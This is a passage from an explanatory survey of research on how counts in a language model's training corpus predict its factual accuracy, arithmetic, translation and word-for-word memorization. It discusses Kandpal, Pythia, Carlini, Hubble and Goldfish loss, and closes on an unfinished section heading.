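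The order applies to claims about causes. Weaker evidence is often enough to forecast what a model will do. If the number of pages about a landmark reliably predicts whether a model gives its date correctly, the forecast is good even if the landmark's fame explains both. A false belief about the cause does harm when somebody acts on it, for instance by deleting a set of documents and expecting the behaviour to disappear.

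## Can the corpus tell us what a model will know and be able to do?

To test whether a model knows the facts its corpus mentions often, researchers count the training documents that support a fact and check whether the model answers the matching question correctly. These counts predict a model's average accuracy on factual questions well, and a retraining experiment indicates that much of this relationship is causal. The evidence for a similar relationship in skills such as arithmetic and translation is weaker and more mixed.

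### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied questions with short factual answers, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence, and called this the relevant document count. They did not search for an exact sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence" because that would miss paraphrases.

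Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking because searching for the two names as strings of letters can miss documents that call the poet Alighieri and include ones where Florence is a woman's name. An entity-linking program finds the names in a text, works out from the context which person, place or thing each one refers to, and labels it with an entry in a standard database. The program took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to go through 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, C4 and the English part of ROOTS. For every entity, the team kept a list of the documents that mention it. The relevant documents for a question were those on both entities' lists.

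They ran the same program on the questions. A question can have several accepted answers (for Dante, "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy"), so they took the most common entity among the answers. They paired it with whichever entity in the question shared the most documents with it. They dropped questions without a recognisable entity and questions with a count of zero, since a zero probably meant the linking had failed. The results therefore cover only facts whose two entities appear together at least once in the corpus.

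A document can mention both entities and still contain nothing useful. The team read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and 40% were irrelevant. One question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A relevant but insufficient document might mention that he designed the Chrysler Building but leave out its height. The count is therefore a rough measure, with a precision of about 60%. Random errors like these usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

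The team then tested BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family on TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by quiz enthusiasts. Each prompt began with four solved examples, and an answer had to match an accepted one exactly. The largest BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing the model's size as well as the number of relevant documents.

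A simpler count would have predicted accuracy less well. The number of documents that mention Dante, or the number that mention Florence, correlates with accuracy because famous people and places appear alongside many others. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the model's size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions about such facts. Extending the line that far is risky, so the calculation is better evidence of how slowly BLOOM improved than of what a later model would need.

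Retrieval was a remedy that required far fewer resources. The researchers used BM25 to find three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question and put them in the prompt. This made the GPT-Neo models more accurate at every document count, especially on rare facts. The relevant document count is therefore mainly useful for predicting what a model can answer from its parameters alone.

### Are rare facts just harder?

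Kandpal and colleagues first used human answers to check whether models make more errors on questions about obscure things because those questions are harder, rather than because few documents cover them. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, includes questions that five people answered separately. The team compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of what the models did.

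This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models had to answer from memory. When the team gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage containing the answer, the models, like the people, did better on the rarer questions. So rare questions are not harder to understand. Their answers could still be harder to recall for some reason besides frequency, for example because an obscure name is long and the model has to produce every part of it correctly.

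The retraining experiment deals with this possibility much better. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts. They deleted all the relevant documents for those questions and trained a second model on what remained. The second model was far less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, since the first model had already failed on most of them. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop.

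The experiment has some weaknesses. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The team therefore compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, though this doesn't entirely remove the effect of the shorter training. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much other text about Dante, so the experiment shows that the model needed these documents as a group, but not which ones it learned the answer from. The team also removed all of a question's documents at once, so they did not test how accuracy would change if the count fell from, say, 10,000 to 1,000.

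### How the dependence develops during training

Kandpal and colleagues looked mostly at finished models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested models of several sizes on TriviaQA at different checkpoints during training, and counted how often the relevant entities had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. As training went on, accuracy improved mainly in the larger models. The small models still did poorly even when the relevant entities had appeared many times. Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could use such counts before training to estimate whether a model of a given size is likely to retain a particular piece of information.

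Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked inside the models for an effect of frequency. A model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, which every layer of the network recalculates. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the". In a middle layer the model has a vector s for Miles Davis, and at the end it has a vector o from which it picks the next word, "trumpet". The calculation that leads from s to o is long and complicated. For some relations, however, a simple formula gives almost the same result:

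o ≈ Ws + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. Researchers then describe the model as encoding the relation linearly.

The team estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, then tested whether the formula captured the model's calculation. They used it to find a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", applied the change, and checked whether the answer changed. The share of successful changes is the relation's causality score, and they treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect.

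They also counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects occurred together in OLMo's training data. To do this, they rebuilt the batches of text, about two trillion tokens in all, in the order OLMo received them, and searched them in roughly a day with 900 processors. The causality score correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) occurred overall.

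In each model, the relation's score was consistently high once its subject–object pairs had occurred together often enough on average:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI, trained on the Pile) | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

For the two OLMo models, the researchers tested eight checkpoints, and the threshold held at all of them. Relations that were above it after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, were very likely to have a good linear encoding. This suggests that the number of encounters matters more than the length of training. Merullo and colleagues relate the result to a 2024 experiment by Hoyeon Chang and others, in which models retained a fact better after repeated exposure. But Merullo's team did not change any training data, so common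 relations might be easier to encode for some other reason. With only three models, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference between thresholds is due to size.

A model can answer correctly even when a relation falls below the threshold. Stars and their constellations occurred together in OLMo's data only about 21 times per pair on average, and the relation's causality score was 44%. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained five examples. The model must have found these answers in some way that the simple formula doesn't capture. The low count predicted how the model stored the relation, but it didn't mean that the model would fail.

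### Estimating the corpus from the model

If frequency affects how a model encodes a relation, it should be possible to estimate the frequency from the encoding. Merullo and colleagues tried this with a corpus they had but treated as unavailable. They trained a statistical program on OLMo-7B to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" appears in the corpus, using measures of how well the linear formula works and the probabilities the model gives to correct answers. They tested the program on relations they had left out of its training, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

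About 70% of the estimates for single terms passed this test. Without the measures of linearity, the figure was about 30 percentage points lower. The team then applied the program to GPT-J without giving it any counts from the Pile, and 65% of its estimates were correct. A program that used only the model's answers and their probabilities was correct 42% of the time, and guessing the average frequency was correct 31% of the time. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, 49% of the program's estimates were correct, compared with 41% for guessing the average. Its estimates of how often a pair of terms occurred together in OLMo's corpus were about as accurate as guessing (68% against 67%).

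The individual estimates vary widely in accuracy. The program estimated that "Portuguese" occurs 845,406 times in GPT-J's training data, and the true number is 561,005. It estimated 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 when it used a question about who Prince William's mother was, and 131 when it used the same question about Prince Harry. An investigator could use this method to get an idea of which subjects an undisclosed corpus covers heavily, preferably by averaging over many questions, but the estimate for any one name could be off by a factor of several hundred.

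### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

A person who can multiply doesn't need to have seen a particular number often. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same is true of models trained on the Pile. They asked GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared each model's average accuracy with how often that number appears in the Pile.

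GPT-J's accuracy followed the frequency closely. It was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 is the more common number. To summarise the pattern, the team subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the numbers from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth. They call the result the performance gap. The following results for GPT-J show how much the gap depends on the task:

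| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Minutes into seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 82.7 points |
| Decades into years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

For the two conversions, the team counted how often the number occurred within five words of the unit, such as "24" near "minutes".

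Even the least common numbers occurred in the Pile millions of times. GPT-J had seen 23 often enough to learn what it was, but still multiplied it less reliably than 24. The exception is converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With only two examples, GPT-J still showed a gap of 38.8 points, but with more it seems to have picked up the rule and applied it to every number, common or not.

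Biderman and colleagues repeated the multiplication test on Pythia to see when the gap appears. These are the gaps, in percentage points, when the prompt contained four solved examples:

| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
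| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" describes a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation between frequency and accuracy that earlier checkpoints lack. The paper's figures fit a gradual change better. The 12-billion-parameter model already had a gap of 29 points at step 39,000 and 47 points at step 65,000, and the gap kept growing more slowly after that. The difference between small and large models is very clear, though.

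The gap is widest when a model can do some cases and not others. A model that gets nearly every multiplication wrong, or nearly every one right, cannot have a large gap, whatever its corpus contains. The small Pythia models hadn't reached the middle stage, and GPT-J had largely passed it for addition. These results therefore don't show that large models depend more on frequency in general. A number's frequency may help us predict which cases of a skill a model will master first, but no longer help once it has mastered them all.

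The worry about difficulty is more serious for arithmetic than for trivia. The most common numbers in ordinary text tend to be small or round, like 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by regardless of the corpus. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other explanations. Comparing neighbours such as 23 and 24 helps a little, but these differ in more than frequency, since 23 is prime and 24 is the product of several small numbers. A researcher could settle the question by retraining the model with added text that mentions 23 far more often but contains no sums, then testing whether it multiplies 23 better. Neither Razeghi's team nor Biderman's did this, so the evidence for arithmetic is still a correlation.

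### Which tasks follow the corpus most closely?

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four kinds of task using one method, mostly on the Pythia models. They first looked for pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its correct answer. In translation, for example, these would be an English phrase and its French equivalent. For each pair (a, b) they estimated from the Pile how strongly a suggests b:

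P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C(a, b) is the number of times a and b occur in the same document and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. They compared this figure with the probability that the model gave to b when it came up in the correct answer. If the model follows the corpus, the pairs with high corpus figures should also have high model probabilities. The team measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They call it distributional memorization, although it doesn't involve repeating passages word for word.

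| Task | Correlation with the corpus | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | above 0.35 | rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (part of MMLU) | above 0.25 | falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (part of MMLU) | generally weaker | falls |
| Translation (WMT) | not significant | – |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | not significant | – |

The figures for TriviaQA and MMLU come from the version of the measure that gave the strongest correlation. The team's influence estimate, run on a small sample of documents, also ranked TriviaQA first, MMLU second and translation last.

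Wang's team tested translation in six European languages, and the larger Pythia models did better in those for which the Pile contained more matching phrase pairs. Hungarian had the fewest and French the most. Within the task, however, the counts did not predict which phrases the model would consider likely. A researcher could therefore have used the data to forecast that Pythia would do better in French than in Hungarian, but not which French phrases it would get right. The amount of text in each language may well have been enough to forecast the difference between languages. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models transfer what they learn in one language to another, which would make the count for any single phrase less important.

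The researchers conclude that models generalise more on harder tasks and rely on memory more for simple facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly a missing correlation, which could also be missing because they counted the wrong thing. The relevant text for a mathematics problem might be a similar problem with different names and numbers, which matching phrases would not find. Pythia also answered under 5% of GSM8K problems correctly, so the team instead scored how closely its working resembled the correct working. Results from a model that solves so few of the problems reveal little about how a capable model solves them.

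The team did test one prediction experimentally. If factual recall depends on similarity to the corpus, then a prompt worded more like the corpus should help with trivia, and one worded less like it should help with mathematics. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions repeatedly, guided by phrase counts from the corpus. On TriviaQA, the corpus-like instructions gave higher accuracy in all five models, as predicted, by 0.3 to 19 points. On GSM8K, the less corpus-like instructions did better by only 0.1 to 1.6 points, which is too little to settle the prediction for mathematics. Because the team used a single pair of instructions for each task, some other difference in the wording could have produced these results.

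### Predicting the probability of each word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models assign to words in ordinary sentences, the highest figure in this literature. They studied over 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia, from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three network designs.

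They took sentences from FineWeb that did not occur in the models' training data and recorded the probability each model gave to a particular word, in view of the words before it. They then fitted a formula to the logarithms of these probabilities:

log p(word) ≈ c₀ + c₁ log f + c₂ log p₅ + c₃ s.

Here f is the word's overall frequency in a corpus, and p₅ is its probability after the four preceding words, calculated from infini-gram counts. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole run of words, the calculation falls back on shorter runs. The term s measures how similar the word is in meaning to the words before it. The researchers chose c₀ to c₃ separately for each checkpoint to give the best fit. The formula fitted about equally well on a second set of words that they had kept aside.

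All the models went through similar stages. Early on, the probabilities mostly reflected how common each word was. Later they depended more on the preceding words and less on frequency. The formula explained the most variance, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, at the peak of the early stage, when the models had learned little more than which words are common. The fit then dropped sharply, most of all for the largest Pythia models, although it never went below 50% again. The larger models started to do well on standard tests only after the fit had begun to drop.

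Michaelov and colleagues also tried the formula with counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on, and the fit hardly changed. The fit therefore reflects general patterns in English as much as anything specific to a model's own training data.

A formula can explain much of the variation in a model's word probabilities by separating common words like "the" from rare ones like "rhinoceros". Predicting the model's answers takes much more, because an answer depends on small differences between a few plausible words. Suppose that the natural logarithms of a model's word probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. If the formula explains half the variance, its typical error is 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1, so its probability estimates are typically off by a factor of about eight (e^2.1 ≈ 8). If the model gives "Florence" a probability of 40% and "Rome" 10%, an error of this size could easily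 put them in the wrong order.

The test sentences were also unlike the questions people ask. The researchers excluded sentences with any capitalised word after the first, which removed almost all names of people and places, and most trivia answers are such names. They also measured the probability of a word that a human author had already written. When a model writes a long answer, each word it picks changes the context for the next, so small errors in a forecast can soon lead to a quite different text. The study did not cover whole passages or post-training, and an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request or admits to being unsure, depends on both.

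### From averages to single answers

Most of these results are about groups of questions or words. Kandpal's curve gives the share of questions that a model gets right at each document count, which is a good forecast for a thousand questions but much less help for a single one. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions with 10 and with 10,000 relevant documents, and BLOOM answers 25% of the first group and 55% of the second correctly. It gets 40% right overall, so a forecaster without the document counts could predict "wrong" every time and be correct in 60% of cases. A forecaster with the counts would predict "wrong" for the first group and "right" for the second, and would be correct in 75% and 55% of cases, or 65% overall. That is an improvement of only five percentage points, even though the counts differ by a factor of a thousand.

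Forecasts of whether GPT-J will multiply correctly would be much more accurate for the most and least common numbers. Its accuracy differs by 77.6 points between the most common tenth and the least common tenth, so predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would be right about 89% of the time. But this leaves out the 80% of numbers in between.

Merullo's thresholds are also group-level, since they concern the average count for a whole relation. A relation such as "company and chief executive" can be above the threshold even if the corpus hardly mentions many of the individual companies.

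Single answers are hard to predict from a relevant document count, partly because the count shows how closely two things are connected but not what connects them. Dante and Florence appear together in many documents, which is a reason to expect a model to answer "Florence" when asked where he was born. It is equally a reason to expect "Florence" when the model is asked where he died, but he died in Ravenna. To predict which answer the model will give, a researcher would need to count the documents that support each possible answer to that question. Entity linking can't do this, because it identifies the names in a document but not the claims made about them.

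## Can the corpus tell us what a model will repeat word for word?

The number of copies of a passage in a corpus predicts well how often a model will repeat passages copied about as often. It predicts much less reliably whether the model will repeat one particular passage, which is what someone worried about a leaked address or a copyrighted page wants to know.

### How researchers test for memorization

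*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and others, 2022) sets out the usual test. A researcher gives the model the first k tokens of a passage from the corpus and has it continue by picking the most probable token at every step. If the continuation is identical to the corpus, the passage counts as memorized. Researchers choose how many tokens to give the model and how many to check. Carlini's team checks 50 tokens, or about 25 words, while most work on Pythia gives the model 32 tokens and checks the next 32.

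Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, illustrate the test with an invented sentence: "The case defendant is Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud". The prompt is the first four words, which leaves ten tokens, counting the full stop. A model that produces all ten has memorized the sentence. If it writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" instead, only the first three tokens are in the right place, so its memorization score is 0.3. In general,

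score = (number of positions where the model's token equals the corpus's token) / (number of positions checked),

and only a score of 1 counts as memorization.

Neither measure corresponds exactly to what people worry about. In another of the invented examples, the model changes Jane Doe of the United States into John Doe of the United Kingdom, gets the pronoun wrong too, and still scores 0.7. The strict test has the opposite fault, because a model can copy a whole page except for one comma and count as not having memorized it. Carlini and colleagues found passages with thousands of copies that a model had apparently failed to memorize, but many of its errors were in characters that didn't affect the meaning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the strict 32-token test is a robust definition.

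Researchers need the corpus to run this test properly because the prompts come from it. Carlini and others, in earlier work on OpenAI's GPT-2, had to search the model's output for memorized text and identified about 600 examples by hand. Because GPT-J's training corpus, the Pile, was available, Carlini's team could show that the model had memorized at least 1% of it.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

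The team tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models. A random sample of the Pile would contain very few passages that occur many times, so they used a suffix array to find some. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 passages from each of a series of frequency ranges, from six to eight occurrences up to 724 to 861. This gave about 500,000 passages in all. Each model had to produce the last 50 tokens of every passage.

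Memorization rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of each of these quantities:

| What increases | Effect on the share of passages memorized |
|---|---|
| Copies in the corpus, from 2 to 900 | from rare to common |
| Parameters, tenfold | up 19 percentage points |
| Prompt, from 50 to 450 tokens | from 33% to 65% for GPT-J |

These percentages are far higher than they would be for the whole Pile, because the sample contains so much repeated text. In a random sample with prompts of 950 tokens, GPT-J completed 7% of the passages and the smallest GPT-Neo completed 4%.

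It is hard to declare a passage safe because the result of a test depends on the length of the prompt. Someone whose 50-token prompt fails to produce the passage may conclude that the model hasn't memorized it, when a longer prompt would have produced it. But a person who already has 450 tokens of a private document usually has little to gain from another 50, so the longer test may overstate the practical danger.

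Some passages are so predictable that any good model would complete them. To measure this effect, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its success must have come from training on the Pile.

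Copy counts can still mislead if frequently repeated text is also easier to learn. Carlini and colleagues saw this in T5, a family of Google models trained on C4 to fill in missing words. T5 memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because the first group was mostly blank space.

### Deciding the number of copies by chance

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated repetition from simplicity with an experiment. They trained pairs of models on the same English web corpus, but added book passages, invented biographies and other texts to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before adding the texts, they removed 7,540 matching documents from the corpus so that the counts would be accurate. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

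Memorization increased with the number of copies. The texts with many copies were no simpler on average than the others, so the repetition itself must have caused the increase. The 8-billion-parameter models also needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the 1-billion-parameter models did, which agrees with Carlini's result on model size.

Wei and colleagues also found that, for a given number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less of the same added texts than models trained on 100 billion. A forecast therefore has to take into account the size of the corpus as well as the number of copies. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens make up the same share of the text as 80 copies in 500 billion, but an experiment with only two corpus sizes can't show whether they would have exactly the same effect.

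The number of copies needed also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages, four copies had a detectable effect on an 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but the exact-repetition test showed nothing until there were 16. For the biographies, 16 copies were enough for the model trained on 100 billion tokens to identify missing personal details almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. The model was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name.

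*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the privacy danger of verbatim repetition, particularly for text that occurred fewer than four times in training. The experiments mostly support this for exact repetition. But a model can also reveal a detail without repeating the passage that contained it, a risk that counting exact copies would miss. When Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, the models still revealed personal details. With many repetitions, the larger of these models was better at revealing details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

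### What removing duplicates changes

If repetition causes memorization, removing duplicates before training should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 1.5-billion-parameter models that another team had trained on C4 and on deduplicated versions of it. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on that original had memorized 3.6%, and a model trained on C4 with repeated 50-token strings removed had memorized 1.2%.

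Deduplication reduced word-for-word repetition of passages with up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication programs miss some near-copies. A notice that appears on hundreds of sites often has many slightly different versions, and a program that removes only identical copies leaves these variants in the training data. To forecast what a model trained on deduplicated data will repeat, a researcher would have to count the variants too.

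Deduplicated Pythia models have another source of repetition, because their training went through the corpus about one and a half times. Removing near-duplicate documents shrank the Pile to about 207 billion tokens, but EleutherAI still trained each model on 300 billion, so roughly half of the remaining text was used twice.

In newer models, too, much of the memorized text is boilerplate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, found that the model reproduced page headers and similar text from FineWeb, which the developers had not deduplicated as a whole. The main content of the pages it generated differed from the originals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for passages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete and found many software licences.

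### Forecasting individual passages

Suppose an engineer is about to train a large model on a corpus that contains medical records. Before she pays for the full training run, she wants to know which records the model will memorize. She could train a small model on the same corpus and test that, or stop training the large model partway and test the checkpoint.

Biderman and colleagues tried both methods on Pythia and compared the forecasts with what the finished 12-billion-parameter model had memorized. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the finished model memorized, and recall is the share of memorized passages that the forecast had flagged. The table also gives the approximate computing each forecast needs as a share of the full run's, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens.

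| Model used for the forecast | Share of full cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410 million, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4 billion, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12 billion, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8 billion, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12 billion, just before halfway | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
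| 6.9 billion, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, same cost | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12 billion, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model can repeat a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. A small model's failure to repeat a passage is much weaker evidence that the large one will also fail. For every 1,000 passages that the large model memorizes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model repeats 554 and misses 446. It also repeats about 44 passages that the large model does not memorize.

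The engineer needs the negative result to be reliable, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap test model, but a miss could leave her with a finished model that leaks medical records. Suppose the large model will memorize 1% of passages and her records are typical. If the 1.4-billion-parameter model can't repeat a record, the chance that the large model will memorize it falls from 1% to about 0.45%. With 10,000 such records, she should still expect the large model to memorize about 45.

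An error in the analysis code inflated the checkpoints' recall in an earlier draft of the paper, so some of that draft's conclusions were too optimistic. In the corrected figures, only a checkpoint from late in training finds more than 90% of the passages, and by then the engineer has used most of her budget.

These forecasts take only their prompts from the corpus. Biderman and colleagues did not use properties of the passages, such as how many copies there were or how predictable the wording was. They suggested using such properties in future work, and some of the same researchers went on to do so.

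### Different reasons for memorizing a passage

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the passages that the deduplicated Pythia models had memorized into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the passage has at least six copies in the Pile. Typical examples are licences, website boilerplate and religious texts.
- **Reconstruction:** the passage follows a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers, so a model can complete it without having stored it.
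- **Recollection:** the passage has fewer than six copies and no such pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection, which is the memorization of text that occurs only a few times in the corpus, rose from 4.49% of memorized text in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one, while reconstruction hardly grew. Small models rarely memorize such infrequent text, which helps explain why they are poor predictors of what a large model will memorize.

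The recollected passages are often less unusual than their low counts suggest. Many come from legal or religious texts, which exist in many versions. Prashanth and colleagues suspect the model had memorized small differences in translation or in the numbering of clauses.

They then fitted a formula to predict whether the model had memorized a passage, and tested it on passages they had set aside. The formula used the number of copies, the number of similar passages, how common the tokens were, how easily the text could be compressed, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Fitting a separate formula for each of the three groups gave better predictions than fitting one formula to all of them, or using the best alternative division that a computer search could find.

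Including perplexity makes this a weaker test of the corpus than it appears. Perplexity comes from the finished model, and the program had the perplexity of the same words the model was supposed to reproduce. A model that assigns high probability to every word of a continuation will nearly always produce it, so the program nearly had the answer already. A test of how much the corpus alone can predict would have to leave perplexity out.

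### Does it matter when the model sees a passage?

The original Pythia paper and *Hubble* give opposite advice about where in the training data to put sensitive text. Biderman and colleagues had expected Pythia to memorize more of what it saw late in training. They went through the training sequences in order, in groups of 512, and counted how many in each group the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized. If memorized sequences are scattered at random and equally common throughout, the chance of finding n of them in a group is

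P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!,

where λ is the average number per group. This is the Poisson distribution, and it fitted the counts extremely well. They concluded that a passage's place in training has little effect, and that a developer can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end. They did suggest putting it at the beginning, so that an early checkpoint would reveal any problem, but the low recall of early checkpoints makes this less useful than it sounds.

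To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and added the extra texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, and the checkpoints showed that a model can forget such texts once they stop appearing in the training data. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore advise putting sensitive text early in training.

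The most likely explanation is that the two teams varied different things. Most of the text that Pythia memorized has at least six copies, usually scattered throughout the training data. If the team finds one copy near the beginning, there are probably others near the end, so the position of that copy is a poor guide to when the model last saw the passage. Wei and colleagues confined all the copies to one period. No one has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by repeating the Pythia count using only passages that occur once.

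The Pythia test could also have missed a moderate trend. If the average number of memorized sequences per group rose steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, an increase of more than a fifth, the variance of the counts would be about 5.08. With no trend it would be 5, and the difference is too small to notice on a graph. Model size may also matter, since the largest Pythia has about 12 times as many parameters as the models in Wei's timing experiment and might forget less.

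Wei's result suggests that developers should be most careful with mid-training data, which comes near the end of training. But a model may still repeat little of this late text if the corpus contains few copies of it. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese web pages used to mid-train a model called AMALIA. The researchers gave AMALIA the first half of documents from the corpus and compared its continuations with the second half. In over 99% of cases, the longest match was six words or fewer. AMALIA also repeated about as much as the model its developers had started from.

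### Changing the training objective

Two models trained on the same corpus can memorize very different amounts of it if their developers use different training methods. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a fully open-data model, tried to reduce memorization with a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation during training. These tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it may predict the wrong token at any of these gaps, and one wrong token usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

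The gaps must be in the same places in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. The program therefore uses a hash of the preceding tokens to decide which token to skip. If it skips one token in ten, and the model predicts half of the skipped tokens correctly, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens, five of them skipped, without a mistake is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

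To measure the effect of Goldfish loss, the Apertus team trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, with and without it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that with Goldfish loss, the overlap between the models' output and the training text stayed low at every size, though it rose slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model for the texts with the most copies. These were test models based on Meta's Llama design, so the result is only indirect evidence about the released 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

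*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested Goldfish loss on larger models, giving existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters further training on selected documents. With Goldfish loss, the models repeated these documents about as rarely as documents left out of the further training. Exact repetition rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it had already memorized some of the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during its original pretraining. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it can resist memorization even when a model trains on the same text 100 times, but that it comes with no guarantees.

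Someone who counted copies in Apertus's corpus and applied Carlini's results for GPT-J would therefore probably overestimate how much Apertus memorizes. They would also need to know the training objective, which a developer can disclose in one sentence.

### Completing text that is not in the corpus

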